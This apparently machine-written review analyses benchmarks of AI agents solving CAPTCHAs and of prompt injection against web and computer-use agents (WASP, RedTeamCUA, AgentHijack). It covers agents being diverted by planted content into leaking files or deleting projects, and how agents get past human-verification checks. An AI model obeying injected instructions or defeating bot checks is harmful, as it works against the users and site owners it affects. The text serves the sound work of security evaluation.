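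### Did the selection produce the low scores?

Liu and colleagues made about 20 pilot puzzles for each candidate family. They kept the family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. Because this rule selected families with a wide gap between people and Gemini 3 Flash, the size of the gap can't be used to measure how agents do on CAPTCHAs in general.

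The filter doesn't fully explain the result. A puzzle family could pass if Gemini 3 Flash solved 5 of its 20 pilot puzzles, so the model would have scored about 25% on a benchmark made up entirely of such borderline families. It scored 3.2%. The other five models weren't used in the selection, so they should have done much better if the filter had only picked out weaknesses specific to Gemini 3 Flash. Only GPT-5.2 scored higher. The puzzles therefore seem to be hard for the whole generation of models from around the end of 2025. Liu and colleagues don't report how many candidate families they discarded, so it's unclear how difficult such puzzles are to find.

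Another team reached a similar result in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026), a benchmark of 600 puzzles whose content is visible only in motion. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 15.3% in one test condition and 54.7% in another, where it solved 97% of the puzzles at the first of three levels and 21.5% at the third. Motion alone is evidently not a reliable barrier, because results depend heavily on the details of the puzzle.

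Some of the 27 families may also be easier to break than their scores suggest. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read the code behind each family and write a hint for solving it, which they gave to Gemini 3 Flash. The overall score doubled, from 3.2% to 6.4%. Red Dot, the family with the timed clicks, rose from 15% to 100% and accounted for essentially all of the increase, while gains and losses in the other 26 roughly cancelled out. Flash already had the abilities Red Dot required and lacked only the method. Circulating the hint would therefore defeat a site that relied on Red Dot, but would weaken one that drew on all 27 families much less.

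Scores for individual puzzle families are otherwise too noisy to guide a choice of puzzle. Liu and colleagues give two sets of scores for Gemini 3 Flash, both with a reported average of 3.2%. The model solved 1 of 20 puzzles in the hidden-circles family in one set and 4 in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of its five ordinary jigsaws and no other model solved any, but five puzzles are too few to tell whether jigsaws have already stopped working as CAPTCHAs.

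### What 5.9% means to a website

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.059$ and ten fresh puzzles, the chance of solving at least one is about 46%. Because GPT-5.2's score is uncertain, the real figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 70%. Liu and colleagues argue that success rates must be close to zero, because a single breach can be enough. By that standard, a 5.9% success rate protects a site only if the site limits attempts.

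The formula holds if the site draws a new family at random each time. If it keeps serving the same family, the agent's chances fall, because GPT-5.2 solved no puzzles in 20 of the 27 families. If the family scores are accurate, an agent given ten attempts within one randomly chosen family would succeed at least once about 24% of the time. However, *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters, so its later attempts can be better than its first.

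Liu and colleagues expect cost to deter attackers. On their project page, they put GPT-5.2's cost at $6.02 per puzzle, which is $3,122 divided by all 519 puzzles. If the $3,122 covered only the 135 puzzles the model attempted, the cost was about $23 per attempt and $390 per success. Either figure is too high for creating fake accounts in bulk.

By the same figures, Gemini 3 Flash cost just over a cent per puzzle and about 46 cents per success. Ten attempts would cost about 13 cents and get through roughly 28% of the time. The claim that attacks are "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget" therefore holds for the most expensive model in the table but not for Gemini 3 Flash, the second-best.

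A time limit is a better defence against slow agents. The models that reason at length took between 16 and 77 minutes per puzzle, while people averaged two minutes on the family of puzzles that took them longest. A five-minute limit would block agents that slow while inconveniencing few people.

A site could also require two correct answers in a row, which would cut GPT-5.2's chances to about 1 in 285. This would hardly affect the people who scored 98.8%, but they all had backgrounds in computer science. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, who solved 85.2%. At that rate, about 27% of such visitors would fail to get two in a row. The lowest scorer in this group, a participant in their eighties, solved 66.7% and at that rate would fail more than half the time.

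## At which step do agents fail a CAPTCHA?

To solve a slider puzzle, an agent must see the piece and the gap, locate both on the screen, choose a drag, get the framework to perform it, notice where the piece ended up, and press submit. An agent that gets five of these six steps right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right.

Song and colleagues built HLL, released in June 2026, to find out where agents go wrong. The name stands for Humanity's Last Line of Verification. It has ten families of puzzle in four groups:

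| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Recognition and order | Type a distorted code; click icons in a given order; click objects in a photograph in a given order |
| Alignment and fit | Drag a slider until a gap closes; drag a jigsaw piece into place; choose the patch that completes a picture |
| Restoring an arrangement | Swap misplaced tiles; move pieces on a small board to make five in a row |
| Reasoning | Solve a sum or logic problem; select every picture in a category |

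The researchers then change the conditions around a family. They can make the puzzle itself harder, which they do for five families. They can put it on a distracting page, which they do for all ten. For eight families they can switch on trace validation. In their notation, the success of a run $\tau$ on a puzzle $x$ is

$$S(x,\tau)=\mathbf{1}[\hat y(\tau)=y_x]\cdot\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z=0\\ V_f(\tau) & \text{if } z=1\end{cases}$$

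The first factor is 1 if the submitted answer $\hat y$ matches the correct answer $y_x$, and 0 otherwise. The switch $z$ turns trace validation on, and $V_f$ is 1 if the run passes the checks for puzzle family $f$. Because the factors multiply, a run needs both a correct answer and a valid trace when validation is on.

Eight models took the test in the same environment, with up to 20 minutes per puzzle. The five strongest scored as follows (all figures are percentages, and the columns for five and eight families on clean pages are there for comparison with the column to their right):

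| Model | Clean pages, 10 families | Distracting pages, 10 families | Default puzzles, 5 families | Hard puzzles, 5 families | No trace check, 8 families | Trace check, 8 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.75 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
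| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |

These scores may not be Pass@1, since each batch of tests had its own limit on attempts. HLL also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the harder versions remain easy for people.

### From the picture to the submit button

Where an agent fails depends on how capable it is. In the clean-page runs, Song and colleagues found that weak models misread the picture, mid-level ones often identified the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place, and strong ones mostly failed on puzzles that require several dependent actions.

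Only the weaker models now fail at reading distorted text, once the standard CAPTCHA. Four of the eight models typed every code correctly, while Qwen-Max got 56% right. But strong models still have trouble seeing some things. Pick Area, one of the 20 types in CAPTCHAARENA, shows a picture divided by curved lines and asks for a click anywhere in the largest region. Zhang and colleagues found that this region covers 38.8% of the picture on average, so a random click would pass about 39% of the time. The three commercial models in the CAPTCHAARENA test did no better than that, while people almost always got it right. *CaptchaMind* (2026), which trains a solver on eight types of puzzle, analyzes failures and suggests that one reason is that models tend to go by an overall impression of the picture and miss the details of particular regions.

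The next step at which agents can fail is grounding. Place Dot requires a click within 12.5 pixels of the end of a path. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both submitted an answer every time, but GPT-5.4 clicked close enough in 88.5% of puzzles and Claude in only 15.5%.

An agent can also click in the wrong place because it picked the wrong target. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that ByteDance trained to operate screens, clicked inside the largest region in only 33.0% of Pick Area puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues regraded the same clicks against the smallest rectangle enclosing that region, the score rose to 77.5%. They attribute the difference to poor grounding, which grading by rectangle would hide. But only 43% of the clicks inside the rectangle were in the largest region, compared with 62% for clicks placed in the rectangle at random. Imprecise aim alone shouldn't do worse than chance, so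 UI-TARS was probably often aiming at the wrong region.

An agent can also locate an object correctly and then do the wrong thing with it. Misleading Click shows a character labelled "DON'T CLICK ME", and the solver has to click anywhere else. GPT-5.4 passed 23.0% of the time, so it clicked the character in about three puzzles out of four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters, passed 93.5% of the time. Almost any stray click passes, so the higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement.

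Agents struggle most with execution on sliders and jigsaws. Song and colleagues describe agents that understood the task but dragged too far, stopped short, or repeated the same misjudged movement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, UI-TARS made nine drags of 6 to 18 pixels each and gave up before the piece reached the gap. CaptchaAgent, which Zhang's team trained on such puzzles, covered the distance in two drags of 69 pixels and submitted.

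Repeated attempts help to distinguish unsteady execution from a lack of ability. After the first stage of its training, CaptchaAgent solved 42.2% of Slide Puzzles on the first attempt and 91.0% at least once in five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 42.2% chance of success, the five-attempt figure would be 93.5%. The agent's failures were therefore spread almost evenly over the puzzles, as one would expect if it knew what to do but didn't always place the piece correctly. On Patch Select, where the agent must select every grid square that contains part of an object, it solved 9.6% on the first attempt and 27.5% within five. Independent attempts would have given about 40%, so the agent seems to fail some of these puzzles every time.

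Longer puzzles require the agent to track what it has already done. In Rotation Match, the solver turns a picture in steps of 45 degrees until it matches a reference. UI-TARS turned it left, left, right, left, right, right and right, then stopped without submitting. CaptchaAgent reached the answer with five right turns, so UI-TARS was twice one left turn away and turned right instead. Zhang and colleagues say UI-TARS stopped one turn short, but the actions they list leave it four turns away. In HLL, agents failed to track which targets they had already selected, repeated finished steps, or submitted too early.

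Song and colleagues also attribute the low scores on icon sequences, where even Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5%, to the need to act in order. But the same model scored 96.5% on clicking objects in a photograph in order, so keeping to a sequence can't be its main difficulty. It more likely has trouble telling the icons apart or clicking them accurately.

### The last click

Some models complete most of the steps in a CAPTCHA but fail to submit it. In CAPTCHAARENA, 4 of the 20 CAPTCHA types submit automatically when the solver acts or a timer runs out, and the other 16 require a click on a submit button. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 56.6% on the automatic types and scored at most 0.5% on any of the others. Larger versions, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, did no better overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly at procedure, not perception.

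The submit rates support the first half of that conclusion. On the sixteen types, the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an answer in at most 3% of attempts, and an agent can't pass without submitting. But the submit rates don't show that the model had solved the puzzles it abandoned. The 56.6% isn't good evidence that it could solve them either, because it comes mostly from Misleading Click and from Hold Button, which only requires pressing a button for long enough. The model scored zero out of 200 on Geometry Click, which also submits automatically but requires clicking a particular shape.

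Commercial models also fail to submit, some more often than others. GPT-5.4 submitted 99.9% of the time but had the lowest overall score of the three, 49.4%, so nearly all its failures came from earlier steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 69.2%, but submitted only 86.3% of the time, and non-submission accounts for about 44% of its failures. On Coordinates, which asks for the seating chart with a person in a given seat, it submitted 156 of 200 puzzles and got 155 of them right. If it had submitted every puzzle with the same accuracy as those it did submit, its overall score would have been about 80%, still well below the human score of 94.1%. That estimate may be too high, because the puzzles it left unfinished could be harder.

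Training mostly fixes the failure to submit an answer. After its first stage of training, CaptchaAgent submitted an answer 96.8% of the time, but only 54.4% of the time on Dice Count. Further training raised the Dice Count figure to 76.6%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 5.7% to 7.3% because the agent still couldn't count the dots. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite mistake on their newer puzzles, where agents pressed submit without having dragged anything.

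### Distracting pages and harder puzzles

HLL has two levels of distraction. The first puts the puzzle in a dialog box over a realistic web page. The second adds decoy buttons and other controls outside the puzzle that an agent may click by mistake. Unlike the hostile content in injection tests, these decoys aren't meant to make the agent do something for an attacker. Agents clicked on the surrounding page or kept rereading it without starting the puzzle. Some clicked where the target would have been on a clean page, although the dialog box had moved it.

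Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.0% to 79.2% on distracting pages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by eight points. GPT-5.4 went from 70.0% to 70.4%, which looks like immunity but isn't. Its scores on individual families changed a great deal and happened to cancel out:

| GPT-5.4 | Clean page | Distracting page |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 68.5% | 100.0% |
| Objects in order | 43.5% | 64.25% |
| Sums and logic | 73.75% | 53.75% |
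| Five in a row | 61.5% | 26.0% |

Clutter shouldn't make a slider easier to align, but the dialog box also changes the puzzle's position and size, which may hurt one model's aim and help another's. Song and colleagues also ran the two conditions in separate batches, so other differences could have affected the results. The distraction scores are therefore better evidence that agents are sensitive to layout than that clutter lowers their scores by a fixed number of points.

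All five leading models scored lower on harder puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.0%, compared with 97.75% on the same five puzzle families at default difficulty. The hard slider has a smaller handle and accepts less error, but the task is otherwise the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's slider score fell from 92.25% to zero, which suggests that it dragged imprecisely rather than misunderstood the puzzle.

The hard version of the tile puzzle has two pairs of tiles out of place instead of one. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 96.5% of the pictures with one swapped pair and 40% of those with two. If fixing two pairs were just the same task done twice, it should have restored about 93% of the harder pictures. With four tiles out of place, the agent has to work out which belongs where, and its first swap can leave a picture that still looks wrong. People often solve this kind of problem by trying a swap and looking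 at the result. Agents can do the same if they keep track of what they have tried.

### A right answer with the wrong trace

Trace validation lowered the scores of all five leading models and changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88.0% to 23.8% on the eight families that support it, behind GPT-5.4 at 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at 45.0%. The checks differ from family to family, and averaging the two families that share each main check shows where the models lost their points:

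| Main check on the trace | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drag of sufficient length, without sudden jumps | Slider, jigsaw | 98.0 → 19.9 | 84.4 → 30.4 | 82.4 → 9.3 |
| Clicks not too alike in their distance and direction from the target's centre | Objects in order, icons in order | 76.0 → 14.5 | 57.0 → 35.1 | 34.4 → 24.9 |
| No repeated cycle of the same wrong choice | Picture category, missing patch | 98.1 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 44.5 | 97.4 → 36.4 |
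| Only legal moves | Tiles, five in a row | 79.8 → 30.1 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 49.0 → 34.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost nothing on the puzzles with legal moves, which accounts for much of its lead.

The trace-validated scores come from separate runs on separate versions of the tasks, so these drops are not the share of right answers that the checks rejected. Part of each drop may come from chance or from differences between the versions. Some scores even rose, with GPT-5.4 going from 36.5% to 50.25% on the tile puzzle and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 15.25% to 40% on missing patches. Adding the check to the same runs could not have raised these scores, because the factor $V_f$ can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse.

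Song and colleagues don't state how many puzzles each score is based on. For each of the eight models, the eight trace-validated scores add up to an exact multiple of 10, as they would if the model had attempted ten puzzles per family. The five hard-puzzle scores always add up to a multiple of 5, which would fit twenty puzzles per family, and the ten clean-page scores always add up to an even number, which would fit fifty. These totals are too regular to be a coincidence, but a score such as 18.5% is impossible with ten puzzles, and the paper doesn't explain how the individual scores were obtained.

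If the clue is right, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 36 of 80 trace-validated puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed 21 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 19. Two equally good agents would differ by as much as Gemini and GPT-5.4 only slightly more than 1% of the time, so Gemini's lead is probably real. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude could easily be chance. Claude's fall from 88.0% is far too large to be chance, even with only 80 puzzles.

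### Skill, or resemblance to a person?

A low trace-validated score may or may not mean that an agent lacks skill, depending on the check. An agent that makes an illegal move on a board has misunderstood the puzzle or lost track of it, and one that keeps repeating a wrong choice hasn't learned from the result. Both failures matter to anyone who wants an agent to do careful work.

The check on clicks rejects a sequence if the clicks are implausibly consistent relative to the centres of their targets. An agent that hit the exact centre of every icon would therefore fail despite perfect grounding. That may be the right outcome for a website owner, since people don't click so regularly, but such precision isn't a defect from the user's point of view.

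The drag check falls between the two. It's reasonable to demand evidence of a drag, since the puzzle can't be solved without one. But whether the record shows a smooth movement or a sudden jump depends partly on the software that performs the drag. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used browser automation library. The sessions stood out because Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small pointer movements that come from a physical mouse. The researchers had expected the agent's rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting to give it away instead. Switching to another model, or improving the model's vision or reasoning, wouldn't remove the signature that Playwright leaves.

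The framework can't be the whole explanation in HLL, because the models scored very differently in the same environment. On trace-validated sliders, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.25%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10% and GPT-5.4 scored zero. The models may have executed their drags differently, for instance as several short movements or one long one, which would leave different traces of the same solution. That would be a difference in default behavior more than in ability, and a developer might be able to remove it with an instruction.

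Claude Opus 4.6 selected the right pictures in 98% of category puzzles on clean pages but scored 21% with trace validation on. It can't have made many wrong choices to repeat, so the check for repeated mistakes can't explain most of those failures. Another of HLL's requirements, that the record contain enough selections in enough different squares, may explain them. Without a count of failures by cause, the 23.8% average can't be read as the share of puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 solves by a sound method.

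### Failures that belong to the framework

Sometimes the model has no way to perform the action it needs. It may correctly work out that a slider should move 138 pixels, but it can't drag the slider if its framework offers only clicks on page elements. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every system the same five actions: take a screenshot, click, type, drag between two points, and hold the button down for a set time.

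UI-TARS still couldn't use all of them, because its actions don't include a timed hold. On Hold Button it clicked on and around the button until it reached the 15-action limit, and it scored zero over 200 puzzles. Three of the other five open-weight agents (models that anyone can download and run) also scored zero on this type, without submitting anything. Qwen3.5-9B, which failed nearly everything else, scored 97.5%. A low score on Hold Button is therefore better evidence of which actions an agent has than of how intelligent it is.

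An agent may also fail before it reaches the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues ran UI-TARS on Halligan, a separate collection of 2,600 puzzles based on CAPTCHAs from real websites. Twelve of Halligan's 26 puzzle types begin with a start screen. UI-TARS kept clicking the same point on that screen and reached the puzzle in only 11 of 1,200 attempts. It scored zero on all 12 types, but it reached too few puzzles to show how well it could solve them.

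Other failures are hard to assign to either the model or the software around it. Qwen3.5-9B scored zero on Geometry Click, missing even the rectangles around the shapes in all 200 attempts. This could be due to very bad aim or a mismatch between the coordinates the model produces and those the test expects. Such a mismatch would matter little on Pick Area and Misleading Click because their targets are so large. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the misses are all off by the same factor.

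A test in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) leaves the same uncertainty. The test page has a button that appears only while the mouse pointer is over a certain panel. Of the six agents studied, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button. Most of the agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, and their input patterns depended on whether they worked mainly from screenshots or from the DOM. An agent that never moves the pointer won't find the button, even if its model would recognise it.

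## How is a test of hostile screen content built, and what counts as a successful attack?

A CAPTCHA benchmark needs a puzzle and an answer key. To test how an agent handles hostile screen content, researchers also have to define an attacker and what it can do, build an environment where the damage hurts no one, and decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. Changing only that threshold can move the measured attack success rate for the same agent from 100% to 0%.

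The following three benchmarks each score more than one stage of an attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on private copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) added a virtual desktop, so that text on a website could lead to damage on the user's machine. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put an altered image on a web page and followed its effects from the model's output to the computer's files.

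### Choosing an attacker and a victim

| | WASP | RedTeamCUA | AgentHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A post, issue report or comment | A forum comment, chat message or shared file | One image on a web page |
| What the attacker knows | The user's request, in the main runs | The kind of request that brings people to the page | The model's internal weights |
| What the user wants | A comment, an upvote or a thumbs-up | Software installed or set up by following advice found online | A harmless note written from a terminal |
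| Harm sought | For example, deleting a project or changing an account's email address | Leaking or deleting files, disrupting the computer | Copying private files, changing settings, stopping services |
| Environment | Copies of two websites | Virtual computer with copies of three web platforms | Virtual computer visiting the researchers' own pages |
| Cases | 84 | 864 | 120 for each of five models |

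Researchers disagree most about what the attacker should control. Evtimov and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker control of the whole page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect every customer's card details without misleading any agent. Their attacker can post what any visitor could post, but can't draw a pop-up. Liao and colleagues also leave out pop-ups because, they argue, well-run platforms don't let outsiders change the interface. But outsiders can buy advertising space, and *SecureWebArena* (2025) includes both pop-ups and adverts among its attacks. Evtimov and colleagues' objection is also weaker when the harm lies outside the page, because full control of a web page doesn't give an attacker the private keys stored on a visitor's computer.

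An attacker who knows the user's request can present the harmful step as part of it. When Evtimov and colleagues withheld the request from the attacker, the share of runs in which the attack diverted the agent fell from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o. In RedTeamCUA, the attacker has to guess the request, but RedTeamCUA pairs each attack with a request that suits it, so the results describe cases where a user happens to reach a page whose attack fits their request.

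Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can use the target model's internal weights, as in AgentHijack, and black-box if the attacker cannot, as in the other two benchmarks. White-box attacks are realistic against models that anyone can download, but not against models kept on a company's own servers. None of the three benchmarks includes an adaptive attacker, who would study a defence and change the attack in response. *ANGLER* lists several newer methods that at least revise an attack after seeing how the agent reacted.

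The wording of the user's request also affects the result. Liao and colleagues wrote a vague and a detailed version of each request. When a simulated user approved everything OpenAI's Operator agent asked, attacks succeeded 41.4% of the time with vague requests and 21.1% with detailed ones. They also tried asking agents only to find the instructions and leave the rest to the user. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet then carried out none of the attacks, while GPT-4o still carried out 37.0%. A benchmark of vague requests that leave the whole task to the agent will therefore show higher attack success rates than one with precise requests.

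For WASP, Evtimov and colleagues chose actions that would hurt a real user and verified that each was possible on their copied sites. They criticise earlier tests in which the agent only had to print a phrase announcing that it had been hacked. Printing a phrase takes one step, while most of the harmful actions in WASP take several.

The simplest environment is a saved screenshot. The researcher shows it to the model and records the next action the model chooses. This shows whether the model falls for the attack, but not whether it would correct itself at a later step. On a copied website, the agent can keep acting, and a script can check afterwards whether, for example, it deleted a project. A virtual computer also gives the agent files and services to work with, and the researcher can reset it after every run. But Liao and colleagues point out that the virtual computer in OS-Harm, an earlier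 benchmark, had an ordinary browser, through which a misled agent could affect real websites. They connected theirs to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service instead.

### One log, several success rates

An attack has to pass through four stages: the agent encounters the planted content, adopts the attacker's goal, attempts the harmful act and completes it. The second and third stages are hard to tell apart, because adopting a goal shows up only in what the model writes, so benchmarks usually treat them as one.

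Researchers can correctly calculate different attack success rates from the same logs, depending on which runs they include and what they count as success. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It meets the attack in 80, begins to obey in 40, and completes the harmful act in 10. Dividing completed attacks by all runs gives a success rate of 10%. Including only the runs in which the agent met the attack gives 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Counting an attack as successful once the agent begins to obey gives 40 of those 80 runs, or 50%.

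The rate over all runs is a product of three separate rates:

$$P(\text{complete}) = P(\text{meet}) \times P(\text{obey}\mid\text{meet}) \times P(\text{complete}\mid\text{obey})$$

In the example this is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. If a better model lets the agent complete 30 of the 40 attacks it begins, the last factor rises to 0.75 and the product to 0.30. The end-to-end rate triples because the agent is better at finishing what it starts, even though it is no easier to persuade.

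Published studies use all of these criteria. The formula from MobileWorldSafety, the Android benchmark, leaves out runs that never reached the planted content and counts partly completed attacks, so it would give close to 50% here. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, scores the same cases under two rules. The strict rule treats a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack because the attacker didn't get the money, while the relaxed rule counts the attempt as a success.

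Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, say such differences make results hard to compare, and report three levels instead. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, engagement means it interacts with that page, and compromise means it does what the attacker wanted, such as typing something into a fake login form. The compromise rate can exceed the engagement rate, because a harmful download that starts with the first click involves no attacker's page and so counts only towards compromise.

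### Diverted, but not all the way

WASP tests 21 attacker goals. Each is paired with two user requests and two ways of delivering the attacker's instruction, in the text of a post or behind a link, which makes 84 cases. A script checks the final state of the website to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. For the earlier stage, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the attack diverted it from the user's request. This second measure is less objective because it depends on a model's judgment.

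The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Among the agents tested were these (all figures are percentages):

| Agent | Diverted | Completed the attack | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7 | 16.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 6.0 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 3.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with web content ranked below the user's orders | 53.6 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o, reading page text | 32.1 | 1.2 | 82.1 |
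| The same, with a warning about attacks | 16.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 |

Most of the agents were easy to divert, but even o1 completed only 14 of 84 attacks. For one user request, Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled GPT-4o's actions in the version of the agent that also sees a marked-up screenshot. In nearly half of the 21 attacks, its first action served the attacker. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's request and often clicked on something that helped neither the user nor the attacker.

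An attack that often diverts an agent may still rarely succeed. The instruction behind a link diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81.0% of cases but never led to a completed attack, while the instruction in plain text diverted it in only 26.2% but succeeded in 7.1%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which works from screenshots, may not have seen the whole instruction in the link's address. The 7.1% is only 3 cases out of 42, so it is uncertain, as are the other small completion rates in the table. Even zero out of 84 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

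In WASP's main results, which cover all 84 cases, the lowest diversion rate and the highest completion rate happen to be the same, 16.7%, so the two measures are easy to mix up. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as having found "attack success rates between 16% and 86%" without specifying whether these are rates of diversion or completion. A reader would reasonably conclude that up to 86% of attacks on these agents achieved their goal, when no agent in those results completed more than 17%.

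### Equal scores for different reasons

RedTeamCUA combines 9 user requests with 24 harmful goals and writes each combination in four versions. In the main test, Liao and colleagues start the agent on the page with the planted text because GPT-4o often failed to find that page on its own, and failing to reach it doesn't show that an agent can resist the attack. Scripts check whether the harm occurred, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent attempted it.

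Each case runs three times, and one success in three is enough for the attack to count. This rule raises the reported rates. Liao and colleagues also report how often an attack succeeded at least twice and all three times, from which the average for a single run follows:

$$\bar p = \frac{P(\text{at least 1}) + P(\text{at least 2}) + P(\text{all 3})}{3}$$

| Agent | Attempted at least once in three | Completed at least once in three | Completed all three times | Completed in an average run |
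|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 42.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 21.6% | 32.3% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On the published measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly six times as vulnerable as Operator. That figure matters when an attacker can reach the same user repeatedly. For a user running one errand, the more relevant figure is the average run, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet is eleven times as vulnerable because most of Operator's failures happened only once. Operator's rates are also low partly because it asks the user before taking risky actions, and Liao and colleagues assume that the user then blocks the attack.

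They also ran 50 cases from the normal starting point, so that the agent had to find the page first. In these cases the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, and the rate for the Operator with the compliant user fell from 94% to 42%. A later revision of the paper added newer models. Liao and colleagues read through the runs and sorted them by outcome, which makes it possible to work out how many attacks survived each stage:

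| Claude model | Runs | Met the attack | Began to obey | Completed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 50% |
| Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 48% |
| Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 | 83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The attack success rate rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% for Opus 4.5. But among the runs that encountered the attack, the share in which the model began to obey hardly changed, at 91% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 89% for Opus 4.5. The whole increase came from Opus 4.5 finding the page and completing the attacker's task more often, as in the example of the 100 runs.

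Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same end-to-end attack success rate, but for different reasons. The older model obeyed almost every attack it met, and when attacks failed, it was usually because the model got lost or made mistakes in carrying out the task. Opus 4.6 met all 50 attacks, recognised 25 of them as attacks and refused, and completed the other 25. It is much harder to persuade, but the end-to-end rate doesn't reflect that. Someone deciding which model to trust with a computer today would be right to treat the two as equally risky on these cases, but someone deciding which line of research to pursue would be wrong to do so.

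The figure of 83% needs some care. The 50 cases are the ones that had worked best against the older agents, so it can't stand beside the 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all 864. It also comes from 46 runs, and if the attack had failed in four more, the rate would be 76%. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a reported 60%, is missing from the table because ten of its runs stopped abruptly and its outcomes add up to only 47.)

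### From the model's output to the user's files

An attack can also fail after the model has decided to obey. The agent framework still has to recognise the model's text as an action, and the action has to work. In AgentHijack, Liu and colleagues trained an image against each model separately to make the model produce one particular command. They separately measured whether the model's output contained the command, whether the framework's parser accepted the output as the intended action, and whether the file, setting or service had changed.

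| Model | Output contains the command | Parser accepts the action | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS is the most vulnerable of the five models when judged by its output but the safest when judged by the harm, and the order of the others changes too. The overall 20.3% success rate depends heavily on the choice of models, because Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks. Without it, the rate would be 11.5%.

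The steep drop after the first column doesn't show that parsers are good at blocking attacks, because some attacks failed before the parser had any command to reject. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as offline, taken before the image goes onto a live page, although they report all three measures over the same 600 online cases. They add that in these failed attacks, images that had worked offline produced only stray clicks online, because a browser crops, compresses and shifts what the model sees. In a separate check, an image worked in 11 of 12 trials at its original position on the page and in none of 96 trials at eight nearby positions.

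AgentHijack's design raises the attack success rates because every user request already requires the agent to open a terminal, the window for typed commands, and every attack also takes place in a terminal. An agent that was only comparing prices would first have to open one before it could do the same damage.

### When failure looks like safety

In WASP, no attack was completed against the GPT-4o-mini agent that ranked web content below the user's orders, so a test that counted only completed attacks would rate it perfectly secure. But the agent began to obey the attacker in more than half the cases, and it completed less than a third of its users' very simple requests. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", and it disappears once the agent improves.

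The same cause probably contributed to UI-TARS-1.5-7B's zero in AgentHijack, since Liu and colleagues saw it click in the wrong places and repeat itself. Liao and colleagues had left this model out of their own tests because it struggled to open files and find web pages. Excluding weak agents avoids misleading zeros, but the tests then can't show how easy those agents are to persuade.

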